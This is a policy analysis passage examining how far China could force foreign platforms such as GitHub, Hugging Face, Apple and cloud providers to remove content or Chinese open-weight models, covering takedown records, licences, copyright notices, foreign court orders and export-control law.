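The first Chinese notice in the archive dates from June 2016. In it, the Cyber Security Association of China complained about a page that it said vilified Xi Jinping "as a murder suspect". Techdirt's *Rather Than Launch A Massive DDoS Attack* (2016) reproduced the letter, which called the page "groundless and malicious slander" but cited no law. The association wasn't obviously a government agency, though Quartz's *China’s fierce censors try a new tactic with GitHub—asking nicely* described it as part of the CAC. GitHub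 blocked the page in China anyway, so it seems to have cooperated more than its policy required, but only within China.

The page belonged to a repository kept by an anonymous blogger called Program Think. In 2021 Shanghai police arrested Ruan Xiaohuan, an engineer whose wife later concluded that Ruan was the blogger. A court sentenced Ruan to seven years in prison. The Chinese state imprisoned the person it held responsible, but that didn't remove the repository from GitHub.

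Later requests had similarly limited results.

| Year | Chinese requests under local law | Known grounds | GitHub's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | Slander of Xi Jinping | Blocked in China |
| 2019 | 6 | The annual report gives none | Blocked in China |
| 2020 | 0 | – | – |
| 2021 | At least 1 of 26 from Russia, China and Hong Kong | Harm to "national honor and interest", in one request | Blocked only in the places concerned |
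| 2022 | 0 | – | – |

These figures add up to at least eight Chinese requests. An archived March 2019 copy of GitHub's *gov-takedowns* lists only the 2016 notice, and GitHub's *2019 Transparency Report* (2020) counts the six that followed. Russia has used the process far more, with 44 requests in 2020 alone.

GitHub's *2021 Transparency Report* (2022) doesn't say how many of that year's 26 requests came from China, but one was probably a letter from the Beijing Network Industry Association about programs that imitated Xi's voice. Gorwa and Veale found that many of these programs were still accessible from Europe, so GitHub had apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

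The true number of Chinese requests is probably higher. GitHub has clarified that the archive contains only requests that led it to remove something under local law. The archive therefore leaves out requests GitHub refused and complaints it handled under its own terms of service, such as one from China in its *2020 Transparency Report* (2021). GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* records requests under local law only from Russia, and none led to a removal.

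China has sent few requests partly because blocking a whole site is simpler. Comparitech's *Which government censors tech giants the most?* observes that China tends to do this instead of asking companies to remove content. GitHub is an exception because Chinese programmers rely on it, and its pages are encrypted, so China's firewall can't easily block one page without blocking the site. China can avoid this by asking GitHub to hide the page from Chinese users.

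Hugging Face is different because China already blocks the whole site. Hiding a model from users in China would add almost nothing, so a Chinese takedown request would be useful only if it led to worldwide removal. Judging by GitHub's record, American hosts rarely remove content worldwide solely because Chinese law requires it.

China has also been accused of attacking a foreign platform. In March 2015, junk traffic flooded GitHub for several days, targeting two pages that helped people get around Chinese censorship. Researchers traced the attack to equipment alongside China's firewall, and Quartz blamed the CAC. GitHub kept the pages up. A similar attack on Hugging Face might slow downloads for a few days, but it would draw attention to the model Beijing was trying to suppress.

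### Using a host's own rules

Officials might have more success arguing that a model breaks the host's own rules. GitHub treats such complaints from governments like anyone else's, and if it agrees, it can remove the content for everyone. GitHub removed a large leak of Chinese files under its rules on privacy and doxxing (publishing people's personal details), according to SpyTalk. The article raises the possibility that Beijing pressured Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to remove the leak, but offers no evidence that it did.

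Chinese officials could cite Hugging Face's own rules when asking it to remove a model. Its list of restricted content from August 2023, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, doesn't mention government requests, but it covers anything that violates "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record from May 2026, also describes a ban on content that violates applicable law. Hugging Face would have to decide whether Chinese law was "applicable" to a file on its American site, and it would have little reason to decide that it was.

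The 2023 list also restricted content that attempts to generate code for breaking into computers. If a Chinese model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, MOFCOM could cite this rule instead of Chinese law, and it might even have the American government's support. But Hugging Face would probably act only against a model built for attacks or one that had already caused serious harm.

### Hugging Face and the Xi Jinping voice models

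Hugging Face publishes a list of the takedown notices it receives. By July 2024, the list had 15 entries, most of them from companies and copyright groups. No entry named a Chinese authority, and the only government body on the list was the US Defense Department's innovation unit.

Three entries did concern models of Xi Jinping's voice. The list attributes all three to so-vits-svc, an open-source project whose software can make a recorded voice sing. The project's licence banned use of the software for "religious and political activities". A Hugging Face co-founder cited that clause when removing one of the models, and added that the site's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden's voice were still available.

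The inconsistency made people suspect Chinese pressure. Hugging Face at first hid who had requested one of the removals, then said after press coverage that the request came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether officials had prompted the request. A software project might well have complained on its own, especially if its developers lived in China and feared being blamed for the songs.

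There is no public record of the Chinese government demanding that a foreign host remove a language model's weights. The closest cases, the 2021 letter to GitHub and the Hugging Face removals, both concerned imitations of Xi's voice. The lack of a recorded demand is weak evidence about how a host would respond to one, because Beijing has so far allowed its developers' releases and has had little reason to demand their removal. Officials could also have asked privately.

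### Copyright and open licences

A copyright claim can be much more effective than a government request at getting material taken down. Under America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that removes material after a valid complaint is protected from liability for its users' infringement. The removal normally applies worldwide. In 2021 GitHub took down 19,276 projects after copyright notices and restored 85. It blocked 69 projects, each only in certain places, after government requests under local law.

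One takedown notice can remove many copies. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American record industry complained. At the time, the project had more than 12,000 forks, or copies in other users' accounts. GitHub later took legal advice and restored the program, then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such claims.

Moonshot or DeepSeek could in theory send a notice like this against every copy of its model on Hugging Face. But the sender must declare a good-faith belief that the copyright owner hasn't authorised the copying, and the owner of an open-weight model usually has. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, modify, publish, distribute and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 gives similar permission, which is expressly perpetual and irrevocable.

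A developer could complain about a copy that was missing its licence text, but the host could quickly restore it. The developer could also publish its next version under stricter terms, but that wouldn't cancel the permission already given for the old one. The MIT licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", so a lawyer might argue that the developer can withdraw it. Courts would probably be reluctant to agree, since thousands of people have relied on the licence.

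It is also uncertain whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights. American copyright protects works with a human author, and a computer calculates the weights. But a host might act on a takedown notice without checking this, so even a bad claim could get the weights removed temporarily.

At Hugging Face, the person who posted the copy can file a counter-notice. If the claimant does not sue within 14 business days, the site may restore the files, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A false claim could therefore keep one copy offline for about three weeks. Other users could post new copies in the meantime. American law also lets the victims of a knowingly false notice sue for damages.

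Ignoring doubtful claims may also be less risky for hosts than it used to be. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an internet provider isn't liable for copyright infringement just because some of its customers may commit it. GitHub and other technology companies had argued for this standard.

### Licences that would make withdrawal easier

The Xi voice models were vulnerable in a way that a model under the MIT licence wouldn't be, because their licence restricted how people could use the software and Hugging Face enforces the licences of the models it hosts. Some Chinese developers have used similar restrictions. For example, the licence of Baichuan 2, a 2023 language model, required users to obey the laws of the People's Republic of China.

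Beijing could ask developers to adopt such a licence before a release. The licence might forbid uses that endanger Chinese national security, or end when the developer gives notice. A developer acting for the state would then have a much better argument for getting public copies removed, and businesses would have to stop using the model or risk a lawsuit. People with private copies could ignore the notice.

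Foreign companies would notice such a clause and might choose another model. If officials required it for every release, they would run that risk even with models they never wanted to withdraw. They could limit the risk by requiring the stricter licence only for models they were unsure about.

### Chinese court orders in America

A Chinese court could order Hugging Face to delete a model, but Chinese police can't enforce the order in New York. Somebody would have to ask an American court to recognise it.

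American courts sometimes enforce Chinese judgments. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced one for about $6.5 million against an American helicopter maker after a crash in China. But that was a private dispute about money, and the US state laws that make foreign judgments easy to enforce generally cover only money judgments and exclude fines. A court has much more freedom to refuse to enforce a Chinese order to delete something.

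Even a friendly country's court order can fail in the United States. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court told Google to remove certain search results worldwide because they helped a company sell products based on stolen trade secrets. At Google's request, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, finding that it conflicted with an American law protecting websites from liability for other people's content. A Chinese court order that served the state's control over technology would probably fail there too.

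French and Dutch courts would apply their own rules to Hugging Face's Paris office or to Nebius, and they too can refuse a foreign judgment that conflicts with basic principles of their law.

A Chinese developer could avoid the problem of recognition by suing directly in America. It would need a claim under American law, and the defendant would point to the open licence. Any of these cases would also take months, while people can copy a new model in hours.

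### The Export Control Law outside China

China claims some authority over foreigners under its 2020 Export Control Law. In a report for the Dutch foreign ministry's China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues explain that the law's definition of export controls includes re-export, the transfer of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Under Article 44 of the law, organisations and individuals outside China can be liable if they break its rules and endanger Chinese national security.

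Suppose an employee leaked a model that MOFCOM had declared a controlled item. If Hugging Face then let someone in Brazil download it from an American server, MOFCOM could call this an illegal re-export. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had published the model with permission, and MOFCOM's draft export catalogue exempts public technology anyway.

MOFCOM still could not collect a fine from a company without Chinese assets. It could forbid Chinese companies from dealing with Hugging Face, which would stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from posting new models there. It could also investigate Hugging Face's staff if they travelled to China. Both threats might worry the company, but neither would itself remove the weights already on the platform.

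Foreign hosts of Chinese model weights depend on China less than foreign buyers of its rare earths do. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. It suspended the rule a month later after a deal with the United States. Foreign manufacturers had to take the rule seriously because they needed more rare earths from China, but a host that already has a model's weights needs nothing more from China to keep distributing them.

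### Why Apple removes apps in China

Apple has often removed apps from its Chinese store when Chinese officials asked. In 2017 it removed 674 apps for getting around internet censorship. In 2023 it took down more than 100 chatbot apps shortly before China's rules on generative AI came into force. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram after an order from the CAC, which cited national security. Apple said it had to follow the laws of the countries where it operates, even when it disagreed with them.

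Apple had a great deal to lose by refusing. Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, supplied about 17% of its revenue in the 2024 financial year, and Apple's suppliers assembled most iPhones in mainland China. LinkedIn, another American company that chose to operate in China, reported 102 government removal requests, and Comparitech found that 72 of them came from China.

But WhatsApp stayed available in Apple's other stores. Apple runs a separate store for each country, so it could obey the CAC without affecting users elsewhere. Removing the app worldwide would have angered customers and governments in much larger markets. Beijing also didn't need a worldwide removal, because it wanted to control what people in China could install.

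A Chinese official worried about attacks from abroad would need a dangerous model removed everywhere. Beijing would have to make a company act against its interests in every other market, and even Apple's dependence on China might not give Beijing enough leverage to do that.

Companies that do business in China sometimes censor more widely than Chinese law requires. In June 2021 Microsoft's search engine, Bing, briefly showed no images for "tank man", the protester near Tiananmen Square in 1989, even to users in America. Microsoft blamed human error and restored the results after users complained. If Microsoft removed Kimi K3 from its cloud, it could hide a political motive more easily, because companies often drop models for commercial reasons.

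Beijing could press Amazon and Microsoft harder than other foreign sellers, because both have cloud businesses in China that officials could disrupt. Either might drop a Chinese model to protect that business. Its customers could then move to Nebius or Fireworks, or run the downloaded weights on ordinary rented servers, perhaps from the same company that dropped the model.
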